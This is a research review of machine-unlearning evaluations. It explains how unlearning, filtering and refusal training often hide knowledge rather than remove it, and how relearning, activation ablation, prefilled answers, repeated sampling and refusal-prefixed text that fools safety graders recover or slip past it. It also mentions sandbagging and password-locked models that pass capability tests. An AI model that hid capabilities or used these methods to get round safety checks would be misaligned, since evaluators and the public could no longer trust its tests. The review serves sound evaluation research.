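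One example uses *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), the probability of the original answer about one author's working language fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap in wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The model still replied that she mainly writes in English, the fact it was supposed to forget. A model that had never learned about her might also answer English, so this case is weak evidence of retained knowledge, but it shows that the scores fell while the answer stayed the same. On another question, gradient ascent got a score of zero, the best possible, by making the model repeat the word "always".

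### Multiple-choice questions that need no knowledge

A score of 25% on four-option questions is consistent with ignorance only if a model without the knowledge would score 25%. On WMDP's biology questions it would probably score higher, since always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The three language models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. All three were correct on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the test.

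| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model had seen very little of the subject and still scored 40% on the whole test. Extra training on some 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and a more weakly filtered one by only about two points, so the filtered model already had enough practice with the format.

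RMU had left Zephyr-7B at about 31%. The two models differ in training, so the comparison is rough, but a score that far below 40% looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer than like missing knowledge. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of such damage in an NPO model that scored 26% on these questions. Given a fifth option that admitted not knowing, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when it had to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

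Scores based on shared wording have a different weakness. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a question about who wrote the Harry Potter series. One names J.K. Rowling in a short sentence, and the other repeats the phrasing of the reference answer but gives a wrong name. The wrong reply shares eight of the reference's ten words in order, while the correct reply shares only two, so the model that still knows the answer appears to have forgotten more.

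### One reply hides what many replies reveal

In most unlearning benchmarks, the model takes its most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Chat products usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the forgotten answer has a 2% chance of appearing in any one reply, the benchmark's single reply may not contain it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

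Reisizadeh and colleagues built a measure on this idea:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

S is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully one reply gives away the answer, and k is the number of replies. The measure was estimated for values of k up to 128, using 200 replies to each question. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU, where S is 1 if the true answer follows from the reply and 0 otherwise.

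| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never-trained control | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE-GradDiff (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The control's score considerably weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' claim that the rising numbers prove unlearned models don't really forget. The control had never seen the answers and still reached 0.622, presumably because 128 attempts are enough to guess an author's genre or a parent's job. Only the excess over the control is evidence of retained knowledge. At 128 replies, that excess is 0.264 before unlearning and 0.123 after NPO, so a little under half of it remained.

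RULE-GradDiff errs in the other direction, producing a model that almost never answers correctly, whereas an ignorant model sometimes guesses right. The model either avoids such questions altogether or still encodes which answers to avoid. This is not a failure in itself under the definition of removal used here, but a model so unlike the control may reveal which data its developer tried to delete, as Hayes and colleagues found with random strings.

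### Forgetting only what is on the test

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success by one set of questions to forget and another to retain. They then showed that a short program can do well on such a test without changing the model. The program searches each question and reply for the names of the authors the model is meant to forget, and substitutes a refusal when it finds one. It was right on at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget questions and on all the retain questions.

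Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, the filter that had outscored genuine unlearning methods, depended on a quirk of the test. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and for many of the harmless subjects that line contained the word "college". The filter's classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

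Thaker and colleagues also asked about two TOFU authors in one message, one forgotten and one retained. A retrained model made up an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the retained one. A model trained to decline refused both questions, and Embedding-Corrupted Prompts let the model answer both. In another test, they replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a virus name common in WMDP's forget set. This should make no difference, and the untreated model generally did slightly better after the change. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, so it was evidently reacting to the word.

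A model can also lose the text it was meant to forget (the forget set) and keep what follows from it. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested this with a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set, had it write new sentences, and kept those that the fine-tuning had made more probable but whose activations were far from those of the original text. These sentences should be about as forgotten as the forget set. The tests covered three models, two unlearning methods and seven measures. In 61.1% of scenarios, scores on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation, and mostly the new sentences looked less forgotten.

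I think this is good evidence that scores on the forget set don't carry over to related text. It is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because Jia and colleagues did not compare against a model retrained without the novel. Such a model might also assign fairly high probability to these sentences, because of its training on other fantasy.

### Graders misled by refusal phrases

Tests of free-form answers need a grader, often another model. Some researchers use classifiers much like the *safety guards* that filter a product's replies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the harmful content unchanged.

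This changed the verdict of one guard, WildGuard-7B, from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of 282 harmful answers, more than half of those it had caught. Neutral sentences changed its verdict on 0.7%. The likely cause is the guard's training data, which contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless, so the guard could learn to recognise the refusal and ignore the rest. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies changed their verdicts on about 5% of answers, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

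This matters most for refusal training, which teaches exactly these phrases. A model that apologises and then complies could pass a test that uses such a grader. Feng and colleagues cut the average rate from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small number of components in seven guards, so the flaw can be partly fixed.

### Comparing with a retrained model

TOFU comes closer to the right comparison than other benchmarks, because its facts enter through fine-tuning and a control is therefore cheap to make. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the retained authors only. For each forget question they then compute a *truth ratio* for both models:

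R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer, reworded)^(1/length)

The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable just because of their length. If a model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.2 and the right one 0.8, R is 0.25. If the model doesn't know the answer, the two probabilities are about equal and R is near 1.

*Forget quality* measures how similar the treated and control models' truth ratios are across the forget questions. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), or the base-10 logarithm of that p-value. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the treated model's ratios and 30% of the control's are below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.4. A logarithm near 0 means the test detected no difference.

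The result depends on both the gap and the number of questions. By the standard approximation, a gap of 0.4 gives a logarithm of about −2.5 with 40 questions, which cover two authors, and about −27 with 400. A good score on a small forget set may therefore mean only that there was too little data to detect the difference.

Forget quality also depends on the wording of the answers used to compute it. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make an eight-billion-parameter model unlearn two authors. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they computed the score with those original answers instead of reworded ones, it dropped far below −5.03. They propose comparing the unlearned model with the control on text that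 each generates. By this measure, many methods moved the model further from the control than it had been before unlearning.

Both measures still use only the probabilities that fixed weights assign to text, so they show how similarly two models behave now. Maini and colleagues warn that sensitive information can remain in the weights after unlearning.

### When outputs are what matters

When people can reach a model only through a company's interface, the harm comes from its replies, so a test of those replies measures the right thing. Thaker and colleagues accept filters as legitimate solutions in this setting and suspect filters may work better than changing the weights. The company also controls conditions that an output test has to assume. On TOFU, for example, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that repeating a question hardly increased leakage when the model sampled only from its most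 likely tokens, and a company can impose that restriction on every user.

A test of a model's outputs has to cover the whole product, including its filters and real sampling settings. It has to make as many attempts as a determined user could and use questions the developers have not seen. It can then support a claim such as "in 10,000 attempts of these kinds, the system gave a usable answer fewer than five times". The test no longer supports that claim once the company changes the model, the filter or the settings, or starts selling fine-tuning.

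Passing an output test does not support the claim that a published model lacks the knowledge, or that a company has deleted someone's data from the weights. But output tests can show that removal has failed. If a treated model gives the right answer clearly more often than a suitable control given the same number of attempts, the knowledge has not been removed, and no one needs to inspect the model's internals to establish this.

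## What the cases share and why three fields met the same problem

In eight of the nine cases, a later test found material that an earlier test had missed. The table takes one experiment from each.

| Method and target | Test it passed | Test that found more | How much came back | Separate never-trained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing: gender in word embeddings | Projection on the gender direction fell to zero | Gonen and Goldberg: nonlinear classifier | 88.9% accuracy (98.3% before, 50% by guessing) | No |
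| LEACE: gender in activations | Linear classifier at chance | Saillenfest and Lemberger: small neural network | 98.6% accuracy (99.4% before, 53.5% by guessing) | No |
| MemFree filter: memorised text | Exact copies fell from over 12,000 to four | Ippolito and colleagues: score for near-copies | Average similarity of about 0.6 out of 1 | No |
| Approximate unlearning: single images | Membership inference with one rule for all images, below 55% | Hayes and colleagues: a rule for each image | Up to 65% accuracy (50% by guessing) | Yes |
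| Refusal training: harmful answers | No harmful answers to 330 requests | Qi and colleagues: start of the answer supplied | 57.0% harmful answers (68.6% in the base model) | No |
| RMU: hazardous biology | 29.9% on WMDP questions | Łucki and colleagues: one direction per layer removed | 64.7% (64.4% before) | No |
| Copying a control's outputs: Korean | Outputs nearly matched the control's | Lee, Foote and colleagues: 500 steps of retraining | Korean returned much faster than the control learned it | Yes |
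| Data filtering: hazardous biology | Chance level on questions without visible options | O'Brien and colleagues: retraining on harmless text | Nothing | No, but the filtered model is close to one |
| Password lock: programming | Poor code without the password | Greenblatt and colleagues: training on one correct solution | Most of the ability | No, but the score with the password was known |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the experiments also lacked a separate control, so it is hard to say how much of the recovered material a model could have produced without ever learning it.

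### Choosing something to measure

Nobody can measure "gender information" or "hazardous knowledge" directly, so researchers choose a measurable proxy. They fit a method to the proxy, then report a good score as if they had reached the goal. Later, a different kind of test shows what the proxy missed.

The work on word embeddings follows this sequence closely. Bolukbasi and colleagues fitted their method to the projection, and Zhao and colleagues used the same measure for a different method, so both missed the same information. Li and colleagues followed the sequence more loosely with RMU. They used WMDP scores to compare settings and to argue that the method worked, but not to train it.

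Other cases fit less well. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree to show that a perfect filter for exact copies would still leak, and the copied control and the password locks were also built by researchers who expected to recover what they had hidden. These experiments show that a gap can exist, but the researchers were not misled. Belrose and colleagues said from the start that the LEACE proof covered only linear classifiers. With refusal training, the mistake is usually made by people who take a low rate of harmful answers as evidence that the model is safe.

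Many repairs widen the stand-in. LEACE blocks every linear classifier instead of deleting one gender direction, and researchers who study memorisation now count near-copies too. Li and colleagues (2025), who described the squeezing effect, propose penalising the model's most confident answers as well as the labelled one, because the probability moves to those answers. Each change leaves less out, but researchers still have to guess where the rest might be.

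Data filtering largely avoids this sequence. It also uses a stand-in, such as a word list or a classifier, that misses some documents, but it never trains the model to do badly on a test. If hazardous text gets through, the model learns from it and its score tends to rise, so the error is easier to detect than knowledge hidden by a blocked answer.

In 2021, well before the 2025 experiments, Helen Ngo and colleagues proposed filtering harmful text out of pretraining data. The WMDP paper mentions their proposal but objects that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Later comparisons found that the paper's own unlearning method was even more vulnerable to this.

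### Different goals in fairness, privacy and safety

Fairness researchers mostly asked what someone could read from a representation. Privacy researchers asked whether a given person's data had influenced the weights, and safety researchers asked what a person could get the model to do. A model can meet one field's goal and fail another's. If a hospital retrains a model without one patient's scan, it has met the privacy goal for that scan, even if the model can still diagnose the patient's illness and a probe can still read patients' sex from its activations.

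Bogen and colleagues draw a parallel with an older argument about fairness. A model that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending is distinct from the scores it gives a population, and both are distinct from a magistrate's use of a score to decide bail. Changing the model therefore doesn't settle what happens to the defendants. Bogen and colleagues think people confuse the model, its outputs and their use even more with generative models, because the outputs have so many uses.

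The methods also had different aims. SISA was meant to remove the training example, while output filters and refusal training were meant only to change behaviour. RMU is harder to classify. Li and colleagues wrote in the WMDP paper that companies could use unlearning "to directly remove hazardous knowledge", but the survey by Ren and colleagues lists RMU among the methods intended for suppression. Recovering the knowledge therefore refutes the main claim RMU's inventors made for it, but it doesn't show that RMU failed if the method was meant only to suppress knowledge, as the survey holds.

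### Shared authors and borrowed tests

The three fields did not find the problem in complete isolation, because several people worked on more than one of the cases.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Shauli Ravfogel | Iterative nullspace projection (2020), LEACE (2023) | Knowledge traces in unlearned models (2024) |
| Stella Biderman | LEACE (2023) | *Deep Ignorance* (2025) |
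| Christopher Choquette-Choo | SISA (2019) | MemFree (2022), *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) |
| Florian Tramèr | MemFree (2022) | Recovery tests on RMU (2024) |
| Stephen Casper | Probes of the Harry Potter model (2024) | *Deep Ignorance* (2025) |

Ravfogel is the clearest link between fairness and safety. He developed concept erasure with Yoav Goldberg, who had co-written both the critique of debiased embeddings and the study of adversarial training on tweets. Tramèr connects privacy with safety. Casper's two projects concern language models, so his row links two cases within one field.

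A shared author shows that somebody knew both literatures, but not that one paper drew on the other. Ravfogel's 2024 paper with Hong, Yu and colleagues, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reviews work on unlearning benchmarks, where models store facts, and adversarial attacks, but not work on debiasing.

Citations between the fields are also mixed. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, a year before the debiasing method, so unlearning began without any fairness result to learn from. The WMDP paper cites LEACE as a method for erasing gender, but it cites neither the 2016 debiasing paper nor Gonen and Goldberg's critique of it. Łucki and colleagues do cite that critique, as an earlier demonstration of why careful evaluation matters. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language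 Models* (2024) lists two of Ravfogel's papers on concept erasure in its references.

The literatures have since moved closer together. *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024) compares an unlearning method with iterative nullspace projection and other debiasing methods, and reports that unlearning gender bias also reduced bias about race and religion. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) treats debiasing as a use of unlearning, though it argues that general unlearning methods can't balance many biases at once. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the 2016 debiasing paper, LEACE and Deeb and Roger's retraining tests in a single list. These are only a handful of papers, and a full count of citations could change this conclusion.

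Researchers also borrowed each other's tests. Łucki and colleagues took the idea of removing a direction from the work on refusal, and computed the directions with a method they credit to Nora Belrose, the first author of LEACE. Their pruning test drew on Jain and colleagues' study of fine-tuning. They suspected that unlearning would resemble refusal training and used tools that had already worked there. They also list three other studies, including Deeb and Roger's, that tested hazardous-knowledge unlearning at about the same time, so AI safety researchers reached similar conclusions in several ways at once.

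### Why the lesson spread slowly

Different vocabularies may have kept the fields apart at first. Fairness researchers wrote about debiasing and concept erasure, while an early paper on unlearning, more than two decades old, called it "decremental learning", so a search for one term could easily miss work that used the others. By 2024 this was no longer a barrier, since the WMDP paper discusses LEACE under the heading of machine unlearning.

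Sharing the word "unlearning" may have done more harm. According to Bogen and colleagues, it first meant removing the effect of training data, and came to include suppressing outputs when researchers applied it to generative models. They say suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment, training a model to behave as its developers intend. A reader who knew the older meaning could easily mistake a suppression method for a removal method.

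There is better evidence that researchers passed tests along without their caveats. Belrose and colleagues had proved that information can remain after every linear predictor fails. The WMDP paper cites their work but still offers the failure of a linear probe as evidence that its method does not merely hide knowledge. Some of the warnings were in the original papers. Bolukbasi and colleagues described indirect bias, and the WMDP paper says that its method does not stop relearning, but neither paper's main claim reflected its warning.

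Critiques can lose their caveats too. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was designed for attackers without access to the weights, while their own tests assume full access. Their strongest results are therefore evidence against RMU as a way to remove knowledge, but much weaker evidence against it as a safeguard for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface.

In several cases the same people designed the method and its test. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the projection measure together with the method that reduces it, and the WMDP paper introduced a benchmark together with an unlearning method. This can happen without bad faith, because someone who has settled on a definition of bias will naturally build a method around it and test for the same thing. Hong and colleagues also published a benchmark with a method that does very well on it, but they acknowledge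 that the method is an upper bound, because the benchmark contains only concepts the method can locate.

The idea that research rewards new methods more than tests of old ones is a conjecture. It could explain the narrow range of tests that Thaker and colleagues found in unlearning papers, but so could habit or convenience. Several teams tested RMU quickly, which is some evidence against the conjecture. Settling the question would require comparing how often method papers and evaluation papers get published, funded and cited.

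### One phenomenon or a loose analogy

If the cases are one phenomenon, tests and explanations from one case should work on the others. They mostly do for language models that developers have fine-tuned. For example, most of Łucki and colleagues' recovery tests worked on both unlearned and refusal-trained models.

The concept vectors that Hong and colleagues studied also suggest a common mechanism. Each vector is a set of weights that encodes a concept such as Harry Potter or Netflix. After gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or DPO, the vectors had a similarity of 0.999 to their original state, where 1 means an unchanged direction, but the model activated them less strongly. On questions about ten concepts, the average activation of the matching vector fell from 2.50 to 1.42 after DPO. Adversarial prompts raised it again, to as much as 2.16. Lee, Bai and colleagues had seen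 the same pattern with the toxic units in GPT-2.

Hong and colleagues also damaged the concept vector directly, which changed less than 0.001% of the model's weights. Adversarial prompts recovered much less from the damaged model than from fine-tuned models that had kept as much of their other knowledge. Judged by answers alone, though, direct damage looked like the worse method, because the damaged Llama-2 model's answers had a BLEU overlap of 0.46 with the original ones, compared with 0.13 after gradient difference. Prompts in another language lowered the activations instead of raising them, so higher activations can't explain every recovery.

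The resemblance is weaker outside this group. In the fairness work, Gonen and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the treated embeddings. The WMDP team did the same with a linear classifier on their treated model, and it found almost nothing. A nonlinear classifier might have found more, but the methods that exposed RMU were further training and changes to the activations, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a fixed table of word vectors. Knowing the fairness results well would have given the team a reason for suspicion, but it would not have shown them which test to run.

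The cases also differ in what remains. An output filter leaves the network unchanged, so the network contains no hiding mechanism. Excessive data deletion may leave only a sign that something was deleted. A probe that still predicts gender after erasure may be using other information to do so.

All nine cases therefore share only a reasoning error, which is to treat one test's failure to find something as proof that it is gone. The error also occurs outside these three fields. Łucki and colleagues compare it with security, where researchers learned to judge a defence by attacks designed specifically against it. The shared mechanism has good support only for fine-tuned language models, though something similar may happen in image generators. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aakash Sen Sharma and others, which found that leading unlearning methods for image generators only separate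 a concept from the prompts that name it.

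## Whether one test can separate hiding from removing

Weak tests misled people in several of these cases. Designing one strong test to replace them requires a definition of removal that researchers can check. They have used at least five such definitions, and each gives the wrong answer for some network.

| Removal means that | A network that hides the knowledge but passes | A network without the knowledge that fails |
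|---|---|---|
| Outputs match a never-trained control's | The model that copied a control's outputs on Korean, then regained Korean quickly | A second control, if the tolerance is smaller than the usual difference between two training runs |
| A given kind of probe can't read the knowledge from the activations | The RMU model, where a linear probe found almost nothing | Rathi and Radford's models trained without medical text, where a probe could still pick out medical words |
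| Retraining without the data could have produced the weights | An unchanged network whose owner forges a training history | Glarou and Jaggi's model, which was harder to teach medicine than a filtered model |
| Relearning is no faster than in a control | A classifier with shrunken weights, tested at a single learning rate | A network that never saw Korean but trained on far more text than the control (hypothetical) |
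| Nobody recovers the knowledge within a stated budget | Cedar, the sandbagging model that testers cleared after 160 hours of prompts and probes | A filtered model that catches up after 100,000 tokens of medical papers, if the budget allows that many |

Even comparing a model's outputs with a control's is difficult. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small open language models and trained controls on the same text minus the facts to be forgotten. They measured loss in *nats*, where a loss one nat lower means the model gives the text about 2.7 times the probability.

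Training a control again changed its loss on individual facts. 90% of the changes were below 0.93 nats in the median model family and below 2.92 nats in the noisiest. A test with a tolerance much smaller than these changes would reject a good control.

They also checked the controls against fixed limits they had set for unlearned models. One limit was a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to be kept. Another concerned how closely a model returned to the original's behaviour after relearning the forgotten facts. The control met every limit in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and training run. The limits were at fault, since even the original model, which had learned the facts to be kept, exceeded the 0.5 limit in 41 of the 45.

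The usual comparison with a control was also too lenient because it reused the wording from training. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that had done well on this comparison on rewordings of the facts. The models' loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, so they gave the forgotten facts about 17 times the probability.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method reliably produces a model equivalent to a retrained one, and that better benchmark scores are evidence only of better suppression.

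### Building a stronger test

The mistakes in the table suggest how to combine the definitions. Suppose a developer has made a language model unlearn a set of hazardous facts and wants to know whether they are gone.

The developer needs a control model that was never trained on the target material, with other text in its place so that both models have had the same amount of training. Several controls are better than one, because the variation among them shows how far the tested model has to differ from them for the difference to be more than chance variation.

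Both models then get the same recovery budget, including the same search over learning rates, as in the Korean experiment of Lee, Foote and colleagues.

The test questions have to cover facts that the retraining data do not reveal. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) makes this an explicit assumption of its relearning tests. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many evaluations violate this assumption by adding information to the model. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others, which also lets them retrain for longer than they could if they had to stop before the model learned the answers.

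The test also needs enough facts. Yang and Yeung ranked a model's losses on forgotten facts together with its losses on similar invented facts it had never seen. If the model retains no knowledge of the forgotten facts, every way of dividing the ranks between the two kinds of facts is equally likely. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to divide them, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 1/70 (1.4%).

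That would be convincing for one model, but the test was applied to 20 at once. Keeping the overall error rate at 5% required a probability of 0.25% or less for the strongest result. The test could not produce a probability that low, so it could not have flagged any model, however much knowledge remained. With 16 unseen facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test then flagged 498 of 820 unlearned models. The extra facts add little work because no model has to be trained on them.

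A tester should use several kinds of access to the model. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept all its knowledge but had a fixed penalty on the answers it was supposed to forget. It passed all their output tests in 12 of the 45 combinations, although they expect that retraining would expose the knowledge immediately.

The result also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on harmless sentences about the forgotten topic with retraining on harmless sentences that had the same grammatical form as the forgotten ones. In one experiment with gradient ascent, the sentences on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while those with the same form restored the forgotten words after a few.

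Researchers have to run every test on the control too. If Jang and colleagues had run their restoration test only on unlearned classifiers, they would not have known that a classifier retrained without birds could also fail it.

### The recovery curve in an invented example

The last part of the test is to record accuracy throughout retraining, because the result depends on when the tester measures it. In an invented example, a model answers 65% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Its developer tries two unlearning methods, trains a control, and then retrains all three models on general texts about the subject.

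| Retraining steps | Control | Method one | Method two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 31% | 58% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Before retraining, the three models look the same. A useful measure of what comes back is the share of the gap between the control and the original model that retraining restores:

share restored = (treated − control) / (original − control)

After 100 steps, this is (58 − 31) / (65 − 31) = 27/34, or 79%, for method one, and (33 − 31) / (65 − 31) = 2/34, or 6%, for method two. Method one mostly hid the knowledge. Method two either removed most of it or hid it too well for 100 steps to uncover.

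After 10,000 steps, the share is 0% for both methods. By then the control has learned the answers from the retraining texts, so the test can no longer separate recovery from learning, and the 0% is not evidence of perfect removal. If the tested facts were impossible to learn from those texts, the control would stay near 30% and the test would still be informative after many steps.

Other measures give a different impression of the same results. The table assumes that the original model still scores 65% after the same retraining.

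| Measure after 100 steps | Control | Method one | Method two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap restored | 0% | 79% | 6% |
| Deeb and Roger's recovery rate (accuracy divided by the original's) | 48% | 89% | 51% |
| Dorna and colleagues' ratio (control's gain divided by the model's gain) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The recovery rate of 51% is less impressive than it sounds, because the control gets 48%. Dorna and colleagues' ratio makes method two look poor because it compares a gain of one point with a gain of three. Both measures are useful, but they are hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies.

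The 6% is also uncertain. With 1,000 questions, the difference between 33% and 31% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the true difference could be as large as 6 points, or 18% of the gap. With 157 questions, as in each of Deeb and Roger's held-out sets, the difference could be as large as 12 points, or 36% of the gap. Variation between controls would widen these ranges.

Some studies now report how quickly the control model relearns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains models again on invented authors they had forgotten, and compares their gains with those of a control retrained without those authors. Models treated with the paper's own method, DareU, regained the answers more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" replies, but faster than the control.

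### Uncertainty as a sign of removal

Three proposals each cover part of such a test. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define removal by how uncertain a model is. If P(y) is the probability that a model gives to answer y, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

which is zero when the model is sure and highest when all answers are equally probable. By their definition, a model has lost a fact if its entropy on the question is about the same as that of a model trained without the fact. *Obfuscation*, their word for hiding a fact behind wrong ones, moves probability to a few false answers and leaves the entropy too low.

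The paper that introduced DF-MCQ compares it with WHP+, which trains a model on false information about a person. DF-MCQ trains the model to give every option of a multiple-choice question about the person the same probability, and to answer questions about other people as before. The tests cover real people from Wikipedia and use open questions, yes-or-no questions and questions with five options.

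| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Says yes when the suggested answer is true | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Says no when the suggested answer is false (answers used in WHP+ training) | 69.6% | 0% | 41.9% |
| Accuracy with five options (guessing gives 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Entropy with five options (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

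The five-option questions show that WHP+ left some knowledge in place. The yes-or-no questions are less informative about this, because the WHP+ model answered yes to every suggested answer, true or false.

The evidence that DF-MCQ removes knowledge is much weaker. Sun and colleagues' definition requires a model trained without the fact, but they did not train one. They used near-maximum entropy as the target instead. A model can reach maximum entropy by learning to spread its probability evenly over the answers whenever a certain name appears, while still storing the person's birthplace. They argue that the easiest way for training to make the answers equally likely is to delete the link between the person and the fact. But hiding the fact is often a smaller change, and they did not retrain the model or probe its activations to check whether the fact was still there. They themselves see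 "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning.

### Splitting information into lost and kept

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look inside the model instead. Let Y record whether a text belonged to the forgotten data, and let B and U be the activations that the text produces before and after unlearning. The information that B carries about Y has two parts:

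I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information in both B and U)

They call the part found only in B *unlearned knowledge* and the shared part *residual knowledge*. To estimate the shared part, they train one linear classifier on each model's activations to predict Y, and penalise the classifiers for disagreeing. Whatever both classifiers can predict while agreeing counts as shared. Y has two values, so the total is at most one bit.

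The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget invented authors. SimNPO is a variant of NPO. The last row is simple addition.

| Bits | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 | – |
| Residual | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 | – |

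The control scores almost zero, as it should in a sound test. Residual knowledge also helps predict recovery. In Llama models, its correlation with the success of further training was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a strong membership inference measure. Its correlation with the success of removing a direction from the activations was 0.45, compared with 0.24 for the membership inference measure.

However, some of the estimates must be off. By the equation, the two parts should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same whichever method is then applied. The sums range from 0.63 to 0.89.

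RMU's low score is a more serious concern, because linear probes had also found little in the RMU models from which Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous biology knowledge. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so a low score is weak evidence of removal, even though a high score is good evidence that something remains. The score also does not measure whether a model still knows what a text said, because the label Y records only whether the text was in the forgotten data.

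### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version of its own model

OpenAI applied the budget definition to a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, before releasing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

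Further training brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. It also improved the biology scores substantially, though partly because the model had stopped refusing. Hacking scores hardly changed. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one biology test but trailed it on the others and on hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the threshold either.

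This test estimates the most a model can do, which may be enough to decide whether to release it. If the best available effort leaves a model below a dangerous level, it matters little whether the rest of the skill is hidden or absent. But a weak effort would make the estimate too low. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among their limitations. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They warn that comparing each release only with existing models could let a series of small increases in capability add up to a dangerous one.

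One comparison in the study comes closer to testing removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in that way. After both models were given the same training not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology.

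The reduction therefore seems to have removed little that these tests measure, although the models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also gain little by training the model on more biology text, but they did not try this. They say that putting the filtered documents back could raise the model's abilities further.

### Objections to a common test

The most practical objection is that a full test would need a new control for every target. A developer can instead test the unlearning method on a small model, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did, but the result may not hold for a full-size one.

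Yang and Yeung's ranking test instead takes its baseline from the model itself, by comparing forgotten facts with invented ones the model has never seen. On a final set of questions, the original models failed the test in all 45 combinations and the controls passed in 44, so for invented facts it is a good substitute.

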